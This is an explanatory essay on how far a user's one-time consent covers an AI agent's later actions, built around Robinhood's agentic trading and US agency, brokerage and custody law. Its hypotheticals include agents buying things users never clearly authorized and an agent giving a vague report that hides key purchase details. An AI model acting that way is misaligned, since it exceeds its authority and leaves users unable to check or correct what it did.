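# Consent and Scope of Authority When Users Give AI Agents Standing Discretion

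## What standing discretion is and why one-time consent is in question

Standing discretion is authority to choose and carry out actions for someone else over time without asking about each one. Stockbrokers, trustees and property managers have long held it, and AI agents now hold it too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying or trading. The user is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The user gives the agent authority through a grant, which is often a single click or signature. The agent may then carry out thousands of actions that the user never sees in advance. A grant's scope is the set of actions it covers, and for AI agents it is often unclear.

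### Robinhood's agents

On May 27, 2026, the American retail brokerage Robinhood brought the problem to a mass market by opening its trading platform to AI agents that customers bring from elsewhere (Robinhood, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI software use outside apps and services. Robinhood was the first major American retail brokerage to do this for securities trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026).

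According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer sets up the service by adding Robinhood's link to an AI platform such as Claude or ChatGPT, logging in, and opening and funding a separate "agentic" account. By creating that account, the customer authorizes the outside agent to view account data and execute trades. Robinhood warns that the agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one, and that it may misread instructions or act on outdated information. The customer accepts all the risk, and Robinhood disclaims any supervision of outside agents. The agent can trade only in the agentic account, but it can see the positions, balances and order history of every Robinhood account the customer holds.

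The May launch was for technically skilled early adopters. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced a version for everyone else, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the company's app. The customer names the agent, opens an agentic account, chooses a model from an AI company such as OpenAI, and gives the agent instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week. Robinhood was more cautious, saying that eligible customers in the United States would get the agents "soon". On October 27 the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that agents now worked directly in the app, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call.

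Robinhood also announced Loops, a feature that turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. The agent might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. The customer can switch a Loop off at any time. Loops were not yet available in September, and the comparison site Finder still listed them as coming soon in a later review. But customers could already give an agent lasting instructions without Loops. One of Robinhood's sample instructions for outside agents is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2 percent or more in a day.

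Some limits on these agents are fixed. An agent cannot trade with money outside the agentic account, and Finder reports that within the account it cannot place multi-leg options orders or transfer crypto, among other things. Customers control other limits through settings. By default, Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade a built-in agent makes, but they can turn this off at any time (Roberts describes approval as opt-in, which does not match the company's account). Roberts adds that users can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood promised in May that outside agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but Finder found that trade approvals had still not reached every customer who uses an outside agent. Robinhood also launched a virtual credit card for agents in May, which lets the agent buy without asking unless the customer opts in to approving each purchase.

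Uptake has grown quickly from a low base. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, or about half a percent of the total. At the time of the October call, the accounts held over $250 million, or less than $2,000 per customer. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that some people seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others set agents to compete against each other or against themselves. Experience so far comes largely from experiments with modest sums, so it is weak evidence of how people will behave once an agent manages most of their savings.

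### Advice, approval and standing discretion

A Robinhood customer can use the same agent under three quite different arrangements.

An agent that may only advise reads data and reports on it. A customer can ask what risks a portfolio carries and is free to ignore the answer. The agent needs permission to see the data, but nothing it does changes what the customer owns.

When the customer must approve each action, the agent prepares a trade and stops. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an early guide for users of outside agents, lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The customer gives consent between these two steps, separately for each trade, knowing the stock and the amount.

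Under standing discretion, the agent places each order without first asking the customer. The customer consented once to a general description of what the agent would do, and every later trade depends on that consent.

In practice, a customer can easily move from approving each action to giving an agent standing discretion. With a built-in agent, this takes one switch. With an outside agent, one sentence in a chat can be enough, since an agent told to act without asking may then trade without confirmation. The customer signs nothing new, and the account stays the same.

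Standing discretion also varies in how much it leaves to the agent. An instruction to buy $100 of a named stock after each 2 percent fall fixes the stock, the amount and the timing. It is close to a standing order at a bank, and the customer can fairly be said to have agreed to each purchase in advance, because the instruction describes it. A Loop that looks for opportunities overnight could leave all three to the agent. The customer has then agreed to a process, and learns only afterward what the agent bought.

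Robinhood tells customers in the same guide that "all investment decisions are yours" and that an agent may trade without their input on each transaction. Both statements can be true only if the customer's initial consent counts as their decision about every later trade. A single click may be too little to support that, so it is unclear which later actions it authorizes.

Much of an agent's value comes from acting without asking the user each time, and this is a real argument for reading the user's consent broadly. Human reviewers will find it hard to approve an AI recommendation while the trade is still worth most, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a note for financial companies by the law firm Debevoise. Agents also take many steps. Robinhood reported in September that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each customer with an agentic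 account. These uses are not all trades, since eight of the ten tools in Robinhood's early guide only look something up or simulate an order. But nobody would want to approve 200 steps a day, so any workable rule has to identify which actions the agent should ask about.

The argument for reading the consent narrowly starts from what the customer could have known when giving it. In May an agent could trade only stocks, and Robinhood later added options and crypto. Crypto trading requires a separate linked account, which gives the customer another chance to decide. But the instruction "look for opportunities" stays the same as the range of opportunities grows, and a customer who typed it in May may have been thinking only of stocks. If the agent buys an option in October, the company can point to a valid authorization, and the customer can truthfully reply that they never agreed to options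 trading.

### The comparison with finance

The law of agency sets general rules for people who act on behalf of others. Finance has had to develop more detailed rules, and three of its concepts are basic to the comparison with AI agents.

A discretionary account is an investment account in which a broker or adviser may trade without the client's approval of each trade. The client typically signs a written authority at the start and tells the firm about their finances, their goals and how much risk they can bear. After that, the client learns of trades from confirmations and statements. In an ordinary brokerage account, the client decides on every trade, even when the broker suggested it. Robinhood classes its agentic account as "self-directed", which groups it with ordinary accounts, but an agent with approvals switched off operates there much as a broker does in a discretionary account.

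A robo-adviser is an investment adviser that manages client portfolios by algorithm, usually based on an online questionnaire about matters such as age, income and attitude to losses. The software matches the answers to a portfolio, often a mix of funds, and trades to restore that mix when market movements change it. As with an AI agent, one consent can cover years of automated trading, but a robo-adviser's algorithm usually chooses from a short list of options that the firm drew up beforehand. Robinhood offers an automated service that manages portfolios for a small percentage fee through an affiliate registered as an adviser with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The service had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April 2026, The Information reported. The adviser is responsible for the choices in a managed portfolio, but a Robinhood customer who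 uses an AI agent instead is responsible for the agent's choices.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. Registered investment advisers in the United States owe it to their clients. The duty of care requires attention to the particular client. Debevoise thinks an adviser would probably breach it by relying on a generic AI prompt without regard to the client's objectives, risk tolerance or need for ready cash. The duty of loyalty concerns the adviser's own interests. Robinhood, for example, charges no commission on stock trades and earns money from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends customers' orders, so it generally gains when customers trade more. A fiduciary with that kind of interest would at least have to disclose it.

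American courts have tended to hold brokers to fiduciary standards once they take discretion over an account, while a broker who only carries out a client's orders owes less. AI agents put this link between discretion and duty in doubt. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens a customer who relies on one to a customer who asks the internet or a friend. If Robinhood is right, an agent can have a broker's freedom to trade without anyone taking on a broker's duty to the customer. Roberts describes the law as unsettled.

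Finance is worth studying because strangers have long acted with other people's money under one signature. Brokers have traded too often because they earned money by trading, and have kept following instructions that no longer suited the client's circumstances. Courts and regulators have had decades to decide what the signature covered in such cases and what a firm must do after the client signs. The second question matters just as much for software that may run for years.

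A financial mandate, meaning the instructions under which a manager invests, differs from the authority of a general-purpose agent in two main ways. First, a mandate has a narrow aim and a measurable result. Debevoise describes a Reddit user who let ChatGPT manage a live portfolio of shares in very small companies. The portfolio at first beat the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, by nearly 30 percent. At twelve weeks it was about 24 percent behind the index, and later about 35 percent behind. Anyone could see how badly the experiment had gone by comparing the portfolio with the index.

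No such index exists for most of what a general agent does. Robinhood's own credit card for agents shows the difficulty. Robinhood suggests that a customer might have an agent buy a sought-after pair of sneakers if the price drops below $300, book a table at the most exclusive restaurant in town, or order the ingredients for a custom cake for no more than $50. The price limits are easy to check. It is harder to judge whether the agent chose the right restaurant or whether the cake was worth making, because that depends on tastes the customer may never have put into words. An agent that answers a user's mail is even harder to assess, and a message sent to the wrong person can do harm that a refund can't repair.

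The other difference is that finance relies on licensed firms. With some exceptions, American law requires a business that carries out securities transactions for others to register as a broker, and one that gives investment advice for pay to register as an adviser. Debevoise notes that the developer of an AI trading tool could have to register as either, depending on what the tool does. Registration gives the client an identifiable firm that has duties, keeps records and can lose its license. A company that supplies an agent for shopping or correspondence generally needs no comparable license. Many of finance's protections place a duty on the registered firm, so they can carry over to general agents only if the provider, the platform where the agent acts, or someone else takes on that duty.

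## How agency law decides what a grant covers

Agency law already offers a way to decide what an old grant of authority covers. In the United States, it is mostly state law made by judges, who draw heavily on the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). The *Restatement* is a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

In this running example, a user tells an agent in January, "Keep my travel costs down and book what I need." The user visits a client by train about six times a month at $40 a round trip, or about $2,880 a year. In June, without asking, the agent buys a non-refundable annual pass for $1,800, which pays for itself after 45 trips, or about seven and a half months. Judges developed the rules of agency law for human agents, so the agent in this example is at first a human assistant.

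### Actual authority at the moment of action

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants the act done. The belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, meaning words or conduct. An assistant gets no authority from a wish the user never conveyed or from its own theory of what would be good for the user. The agent must also actually hold the belief, so an assistant that thinks the user would hate the pass has no authority to buy it, even if a stranger would read the January instruction as allowing the purchase.

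When a consent is old, its scope depends mainly on what the assistant could reasonably believe on the day it acted, in this case the day of the June purchase. The January instruction is evidence of that, but so is everything the assistant has learned since. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the official commentary, which explains that even when instructions are detailed and clear, an agent still has to decide what to do when the time comes. Authority can therefore grow or shrink while the wording stays the same. An annual pass looks more acceptable if the user thanked the assistant in March for buying a monthly one, and much less acceptable if the user complained in April about a non-refundable hotel room.

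The same timing can hurt the user. If the client closes its office in July, most of the $1,800 is wasted, but the assistant's belief was reasonable in June and later events don't change that. According to the commentary, a principal who grants wide discretion may later regret it but is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts.

### Express and implied authority

Express authority is what the principal spells out. Implied authority covers what the principal's words suggest, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's goals. Open Casebook, a free online law text, gives the example of someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes. That person needs no separate permission to pick up a socket wrench, but plainly has no authority to open a laboratory to develop new brakes. Ordering parts for the repair falls between the two, and most people would call it incidental.

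Courts can interpret incidental authority broadly. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a 1999 federal case that Desai and Riedl cite, the court held that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport.

Desai and Riedl give a more everyday example of their own. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the manager set a deadline and gave no method or budget.

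The annual pass is a harder case. "Book what I need" covers tickets for particular trips, and no single trip needs an annual pass, so authority to buy one has to come from "keep my travel costs down". The pass saves $1,080 a year if the user keeps traveling at the same rate. But buying it also risks money on how much the user travels over the next seven and a half months, and the user never mentioned taking that kind of risk. The instruction could be read to include the pass or to exclude it, and an agent who acts on a reasonable reading of unclear words generally has authority, even if the principal meant something else.

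Whether a reading is reasonable depends partly on how easy it was to ask. If the railway sells the pass all year, a message to the user takes a minute and $1,800 is at stake. An assistant who doesn't send that message will have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable. If the price goes up at midnight and the user is on a long flight, buying first is easier to defend. The assistant with the document was in a similar position, with a deadline running, a manager on the phone and only $75 between the cheapest and the dearest choice. (Some powers, such as giving away the principal's property, generally need an express grant however broad the instruction.)

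Implied authority also doesn't cover disloyal acts. An assistant who secretly takes a commission from the railway breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the pass is a good buy. The user can consent to the commission, but the Restatement requires the assistant to disclose the material facts first. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the user could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A general instruction to book travel doesn't meet these requirements.

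### How authority ends

The user can revoke the assistant's authority at any time, even after promising not to, and revocation takes effect once the assistant has notice of it. The narrow exceptions are mainly for powers that someone holds as security for a debt. Authority also ends on a date the two have agreed, and on the user's death once the assistant has notice. If the user loses mental capacity, authority ends only when the assistant has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the user incapable. Until then, the assistant can still have authority to book trains for a user who no longer understands the bookings.

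Old consents most often fail because circumstances have changed. An agent's authority ends when a change should lead it to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the user tells the assistant in May that the client's contract ends in August. Nobody has revoked or edited the January instruction, and the assistant can still buy single tickets for the remaining visits. But it no longer has authority to buy an annual pass, because no reasonable assistant would think the user still wanted one.

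Often the news is less clear. If the user says in May only that the contract is "under review", the assistant can't be sure either way. An assistant who buys the pass without checking is acting on a belief that is no longer reasonable. Because agents have a duty to act only within their actual authority, the assistant must in practice ask, or stick to single tickets until the position is clearer. This depends on what the assistant knows or should work out, so if the user told only a colleague about the review, the assistant's authority is unaffected.

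The Restatement lists no fixed lifespan among the ways authority can end, but time affects what the agent can reasonably believe the user wants. An instruction that the assistant uses every week with the user's knowledge is hardly weaker after six months, while one that nobody has mentioned or used for five years is poor evidence of what the user wants now.

### What the railway can rely on

The railway cannot know what the user and the assistant said to each other, but the doctrine of apparent authority protects it. Even if the assistant lacked actual authority, the purchase binds the user if the railway reasonably believed that the assistant had authority and that belief traces back to something the user said or did.

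*Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, provides that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, so an assistant's own assurances are not enough to establish it. Under a New York jury instruction that the New York State Bar Association (2020) circulated, anyone who deals with an agent must also make reasonable efforts to find out the actual scope of the agent's authority.

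Suppose the user wrote to the railway in January, naming the assistant as the person who handles all bookings. On June 1 the user tells the assistant to stop, but doesn't tell the railway. On June 2 the assistant buys the pass. The assistant no longer has actual authority, but the railway has no reason to doubt the January letter, so the purchase binds the user. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. To end both kinds of authority, the user has to tell the railway as well as the assistant.

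### Ratification

A principal, here the user, can also approve an unauthorized act afterward. This is called ratification, and it has the same effect as authorizing the act from the start. The user can ratify in words or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. Silence can be enough if the user knows about the act, could easily object, and is in a situation where people normally would object.

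Suppose the assistant had no authority to buy the pass but sent the user a receipt showing the price and the ban on refunds. The user read it, traveled on the pass for six weeks and then complained. A court would very likely find that the user had ratified the purchase. The user can't keep the six weeks of travel and reject the rest, because a principal must ratify a whole transaction or none of it.

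Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. If the receipt went to a folder that only the assistant opens, the user's silence does not ratify the purchase. If the assistant reported only that "June travel is sorted", the user might travel on the pass without learning that it was annual and non-refundable. Using the pass would not ratify the purchase either, unless the user realized that details were missing and went ahead anyway.

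This requirement makes a user's silence weak evidence that they approved what an AI agent did. A Robinhood customer who never opens a log of some 200 tool uses a day has not approved them. Silence after one clear message about one large purchase is much better evidence of approval.

### Software as a tool

Agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and an AI agent, as software, is not a legal person. An American model statute on software contracts uses the term "electronic agent", which Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, called oxymoronic from an agency-law perspective.

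The same term appears in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* by the law firm Proskauer. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. The drafters' comments describe it as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew about it. In one of the drafters' examples, someone programs a computer to order goods when stock reaches certain levels, and the computer's orders count as that person's own.

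The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously as well as automatically, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A user cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

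This is simple and convenient for the railway, but it can leave the user worse off than agency law would. A principal can escape an unauthorized contract if the agent lacked both actual and apparent authority, but a rule that makes every output of a tool the user's own act has no comparable limit. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*'s drafters wrote that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. UNCITRAL considered a rule for finding a party's state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances of its launch, but dropped it and left the matter to judges. Both approaches focus on how the user set up the agent in January, and neither has an equivalent of agency law's rule that authority lapses when the client's contract is about to end.

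Users have some narrow ways to undo an agent's transaction, because attribution does not settle liability and ordinary contract law still applies. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a person who makes an error while buying from a railway's automated website can sometimes cancel if the website gave no chance to correct it. A person whose own AI agent makes the error can't use that rule and generally has to rely on the law of mistake. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a user may also be able to reverse a purchase if the shop failed to apply a spending limit they had agreed on as a check against errors. That would help only with shops that have agreed to such a check, and it might not help even then, because the rule concerns errors in a transmission between the parties, and an order that arrives exactly as the software composed it may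 not contain one.

UNCITRAL also drafted an optional article under which the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Like agency law, the first condition concerns the time of the action, but it depends on the user's expectations instead of the agent's beliefs. The article would rarely help with the annual pass, since a railway has no reason to suspect that a regular traveler didn't expect the purchase. The user would have a much stronger case if the agent bought forty passes in a night.

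Apparent authority is also hard to apply, because the railway may not know that an agent is involved. Consumer Reports describes a "full authentication" design in which the agent logs in with the user's own credentials. The purchase then appears to come from the customer, and any dispute is about whether it counts as the customer's act. In an "intermediary" design, the agent has its own identity and the user grants it specific permissions. A railway that can see those permissions can check the agent's authority and has less excuse for failing to do so.

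### Replacing "reasonable belief"

The tool approach settles whose contract it is, but not whether the agent stayed within what the user wanted. That matters when the user complains to the provider. UNCITRAL deliberately left the relationship between users and providers out of its model law. Agency law covers such disputes, but its test applies to someone who holds a belief. An AI agent might write "the user would want this" in its log before buying the pass, and courts have no settled way to decide whether that counts as a belief.

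*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that treating the provider as the agent is the only plausible fit, with the provider fully responsible for what its software does. Consumer Reports favors a similar approach for the intermediary design. The company that runs the service would be the user's legal agent and could owe the user loyalty and reasonable care.

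The paper also considers whether the software could be a sub-agent. A sub-agent is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the job, as when the human assistant hands the bookings to a travel agency. The assistant needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and is responsible to the user for what the travel agency does. But a sub-agent must be personally liable to the user, and must put the user's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. The paper argues that software can meet neither requirement, since it has no assets and developers' instructions override users'. If that is right, a provider whose AI agent passes work to another of its own programs has not appointed a sub-agent, and remains responsible for all of the work. If the work goes to another company's agent, that company could be the sub-agent, and the first provider would need authority from the user to involve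 it.

Treating the provider as the agent gives the user someone to sue, but it does not supply the missing belief, because nobody at the company has thought about this user's train journeys. A court would have to ask what the company should have designed its software to infer. The provider may also be any of several companies, since one may train the model, another host it and a third build the product. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to limit users' remedies, so the contract might remove the duties that the provider would owe as an agent.

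Another proposal does not require the agent to hold a belief. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, in a 2024 essay that Desai and Riedl treat as a rival to their own view. Ayres and Balkin would judge such systems by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. For the pass, a court would ask whether a reasonable human assistant with the same instructions and information would have believed in June that the user wanted it. This test keeps most of what makes agency law useful for old consents, including the June date and the rule on changed circumstances. It drops the requirement that the belief be genuine, but that requirement mainly catches human agents who know their principal does not want the act, and a court could still ask what the provider knew.

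Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers to build to, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and would not apply it directly to software. The interfaces that connect an agent to other services can restrict what it can do. Training can include a duty of loyalty, which they say current methods lack, and an agent can explain its actions so that the user can prevent or correct them. An agent that explained the pass before buying it might well avoid the dispute, but if it bought the pass anyway, a court would still need a test of whether it had gone too far. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify the problems, and doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

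Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, avoid the question of belief by relying on what outsiders can verify. They propose requiring platforms to admit a user's agent if it is certified as meeting standards such as explicit authorization, auditability and respect for revocation. The agent could do only what the user's account already permits. That would be a useful outer limit, but accounts permit a great deal. The user's railway account, for example, permits buying an annual pass even if the user doesn't want one.

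The objective standard looks the most promising for deciding whether an old consent still covers a new act, but courts would have to decide how much information to attribute to the agent. Suppose the news about the client's contract came in an email in May, one of 10,000 the agent can search. A human assistant might have missed it and still acted reasonably. If a court attributes to the agent everything it could have looked up, the agent's authority to buy the pass ended when the email arrived. If the court counts only what the agent retrieved before buying, a provider could prolong old authority by building an agent that checks less.

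## Limits written into the grant

Under agency law, courts usually decide how far a grant of authority extends after something has gone wrong, by working out what a reasonable agent would have believed. For brokerage accounts, American regulators also set conditions that a firm must meet before it makes its first trade without asking the customer. The main conditions are in a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees brokerage firms under the SEC.

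### The brokerage rule

Under paragraph (b) of FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, neither a firm nor its broker may use any discretionary power until the customer has granted it in writing to "a stated individual or individuals" and the firm has accepted the account in writing.

Because the authorization must be written and given in advance, implied authority and ratification are no defense for the broker. Suppose a client says on the phone, "You know what I like, just look after it." The broker buys a stock, and the client reads the confirmation and says nothing for six weeks. A court might well hold the client to the purchase, but the broker has still broken the rule, and FINRA can discipline the broker for it.

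The words "stated individual" limit the power to a person the client has named. A colleague who covers for the broker during a vacation cannot use it unless the client has named that colleague too. Naming the person also makes it clear who had authority if a series of trades goes badly.

The firm's acceptance adds a third party to an otherwise private arrangement between client and broker. The firm can turn the account down. If it accepts, it becomes responsible for approving discretionary orders and reviewing the account. AI agents usually get their discretion without a third party's acceptance. For example, a Robinhood customer can grant it alone by switching off trade approvals.

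The rule requires a document but does not prescribe its contents, so one line allowing the broker to trade "as you see fit" would satisfy paragraph (b). It limits the trading itself only by banning transactions that are excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account. A client who signs knows who has discretion, but the extent of that discretion can still be a question of agency law.

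### Discretion that lapses at the end of the day

A client can leave the price and timing of an order to the broker without any of this paperwork, as long as the order is for "a definite amount of a specified security". That permission expires at the end of the business day on which the client gave it, unless the client signs and dates a specific written statement saying otherwise. The broker must record any use of the permission on the order ticket.

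A client who calls in the morning and says "sell 200 shares of Ford when the price looks good" has given this kind of permission. The broker can wait until the afternoon to sell, but can't use the same instruction the next day. "Sell some Ford" needs the full written authorization because the client hasn't specified the amount, and so does "buy 200 shares of a good carmaker", because the client hasn't chosen the stock.

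FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-63* (2009) confirms that the client can give this one-day permission orally. That is a good reason to keep it short, since the only evidence may be two people's memories of a phone call. The client was also thinking of that day's market, and if the permission never lapsed, a broker could use old calls to build something close to a discretionary account. Large institutions, such as banks and insurers, can leave orders of this kind open until they cancel them. FINRA declined in 2015 to extend that to ordinary customers because it thought their longer-lasting orders needed the full rule's protections.

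Under this exception, discretion expires unless the customer acts to extend it. Standing instructions to AI agents tend to continue until the user remembers to stop them. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock after every 2 percent fall has no end date and no limit on the total, so in a long slump the agent could spend far more than the customer intended.

### Two rulebooks and a failed revision

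The wording of Rule 3260 is older than FINRA, which was formed in 2007 from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Each had its own rule on discretionary accounts. Rule 3260 reproduces NASD's. The NYSE rule also required the date of the grant and the signature of the person receiving the power, and a supervisor had to approve before an employee used it. It covered orders from outsiders too, such as a relative trading for the customer. (NASD had similar signature and date requirements in a separate rule on records.)

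A date on the grant shows whether a disputed trade came before or after it. A signature makes it hard for the recipient to deny accepting the authority. When FINRA tried to merge the two rules in 2009, it also proposed that the manager who accepts an account and approves its orders must be someone other than the person trading it. Otherwise, a broker who also runs the branch could approve their own trades.

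A second attempt, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015), addressed the gap concerning the authorization's contents. It would have let brokers use discretion only in the manner and on the terms the customer's authorization specified. A firm could have accepted a third party's order only if it fell within the scope the customer had set. The authorization would have limited the broker's power as well as proving that the customer had granted it.

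The industry objected mainly to other parts, and none of the objections in the summary by SIFMA (2015), the trade association for American securities firms, concerned the duty to stay within written terms. SIFMA supported the aim of preventing unauthorized and excessive trading but opposed requiring outsiders with authority over an account to sign by hand. This would have been new for most of FINRA's more than 4,000 member firms, since fewer than 200 belonged to the NYSE. SIFMA argued that customers who hire an advisory firm typically authorize the firm and not particular employees, who come and go. It also reported finding no research to show that signing by hand makes people more accountable. These are reasonable points, though SIFMA was speaking for the firms that would bear the costs.

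FINRA adopted neither version. In 2019 it moved the old NASD wording to its current place, so as of late 2026 the rule still does not expressly limit a broker to the terms of the customer's authorization.

SIFMA's point about firms and employees also applies to AI agents. A user might authorize a company, a product or a particular model. A provider that replaces the model changes whose judgment the user is relying on, even if the product keeps its name. The 2015 proposal also exempted online accounts where the customer had shared access and the firm had no reason to know that someone else was placing the order. An AI agent that logs in with the user's password could fall under such an exemption, but one that connects through a dedicated link, as outside agents do at Robinhood, could not, because the firm knows where its orders come from.

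### Trading without withdrawing

In finance, a grant can also withhold one power entirely. Under a limited trading authorization, a standard brokerage form, the account holder lets someone else buy and sell in the account but not withdraw money or securities. That person can still lose money through bad trades but can't transfer it to their own bank account.

The SEC's custody rule for investment advisers draws a similar line between trading assets and withdrawing them. An adviser has custody of a client's assets if it holds them or has any authority to obtain possession of them, including by telling the client's bank or broker to release them. An adviser with custody generally has to keep the assets with a qualified custodian, such as a bank, and have an independent accountant check them in a surprise visit each year. Authority to trade has not traditionally counted as custody. In an ordinary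 securities trade, the custodian releases cash only when the securities arrive (delivery versus payment), so an order to trade is hard to turn into a withdrawal.

Written authority to withdraw a client's funds can be enough to give an adviser custody of them. Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update February 2026* (2026) describes an SEC order against advisers whose client agreements let them instruct withdrawals. The SEC found that the advisers had custody and had violated the annual examination requirement. The penalties, $85,000 and $65,000, also covered other violations. Under a similar rule, an AI provider that asks for every permission at setup, in case one proves useful later, would run a similar risk.

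In 2023 the SEC proposed to abandon the traditional line by counting discretionary trading authority as custody even if the adviser could not obtain possession of the assets, according to Law360's *SEC's Proposed Custody Rule Changes And What They Mean*. Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* describes a limited exception from the surprise examination for discretion confined to delivery-versus-payment trades. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, complained that advisers could gain custody of thousands more accounts even though their relationships with clients had not changed. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review*.

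On October 1, 2026, the SEC proposed a new version that instead aims to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering the custody requirements, according to Shaw's *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (2026). It would also let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves in limited circumstances, according to HedgeCo.Net's *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026). The proposal is not final, and comments are due by December 7, according to PRIA's *SEC Seeks Input to Keep Investment Rules Intact*.

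The new proposal generally separates trading from custody but allows one firm to have both powers over some crypto. Crypto shows how much this separation depends on a third party, because the private key to a simple wallet can sign a transfer to a stranger as well as a trade. An AI agent that holds the key has both powers, whatever its instructions, unless another party or the wallet's software has to approve transfers.

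Even with a reliable custodian, the power to trade can alone be used to empty an account. Someone who gains control of an agent's trading could have it buy a thinly traded stock from an accomplice at an inflated price. The account receives a security for its money, but the security is nearly worthless. This risk is the best argument for the SEC's 2023 approach, although an annual check that the assets are still there would do little to stop such a trade.

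### Powers that pass only by name

The law on powers of attorney offers another model. A power of attorney is a document in which one person (the principal) authorizes another (the agent) to act for them, often in case the principal later loses mental capacity. More than half of American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006. Under the act, a principal can grant authority to do everything the principal could do, including selling the house or running the family business. Even then, unless the document expressly grants the power, the agent cannot make gifts, change who inherits under a life insurance policy, create or amend a trust, or delegate the authority to someone else. On the act's optional form, the principal has to initial each of these powers separately to grant it, below a warning about how they could affect the principal's property.

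An agent with general authority can sell the principal's house but can't give away the principal's watch. The drafters excluded gifts and changes of beneficiary from general authority because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. A gift, unlike a sale, brings in no money. A change of beneficiary takes nothing from the principal during life, so nobody may notice it until the principal has died and can no longer object. Agents can also use these powers to enrich themselves, so the act bars an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using even an expressly granted power to take the principal's property, unless the document allows it.

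General words are also weak evidence of consent to such acts. Someone who signs a form covering "all acts" is probably thinking about bills and repairs. If the principal has to name the power, a court does not have to guess whether they had gifts in mind. Even when the power is named, an agent with general authority to make gifts can give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026, unless the document provides otherwise.

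### A list for AI agents

A similar list for AI agents would most obviously include the power to move money out, but a shopping agent has to be able to pay. On the model of delivery versus payment, general words could cover paying a shop for something the user receives, while gifts, loans and transfers to other people would need an express grant. A 2017 SEC staff letter on standing instructions to pay third parties provides a usable form of such a grant. The client names the payee in a signed instruction to the custodian, and the adviser may then direct payments to that payee but cannot substitute another. An AI agent could pay the user's rent on those terms without gaining a general power to send money.

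Every purchase is a contract, so the grant needs to distinguish between kinds of contract. A train ticket binds the user for one journey at a known price. A subscription that renews automatically, a loan, a personal guarantee or a waiver of the right to sue can bind the user long after the agent has finished its task. Authority to "book what I need" should not extend to these longer commitments unless the user has named them. The $1,800 annual pass is harder to classify, because the price is fixed but the user pays in advance for months of travel they may not take.

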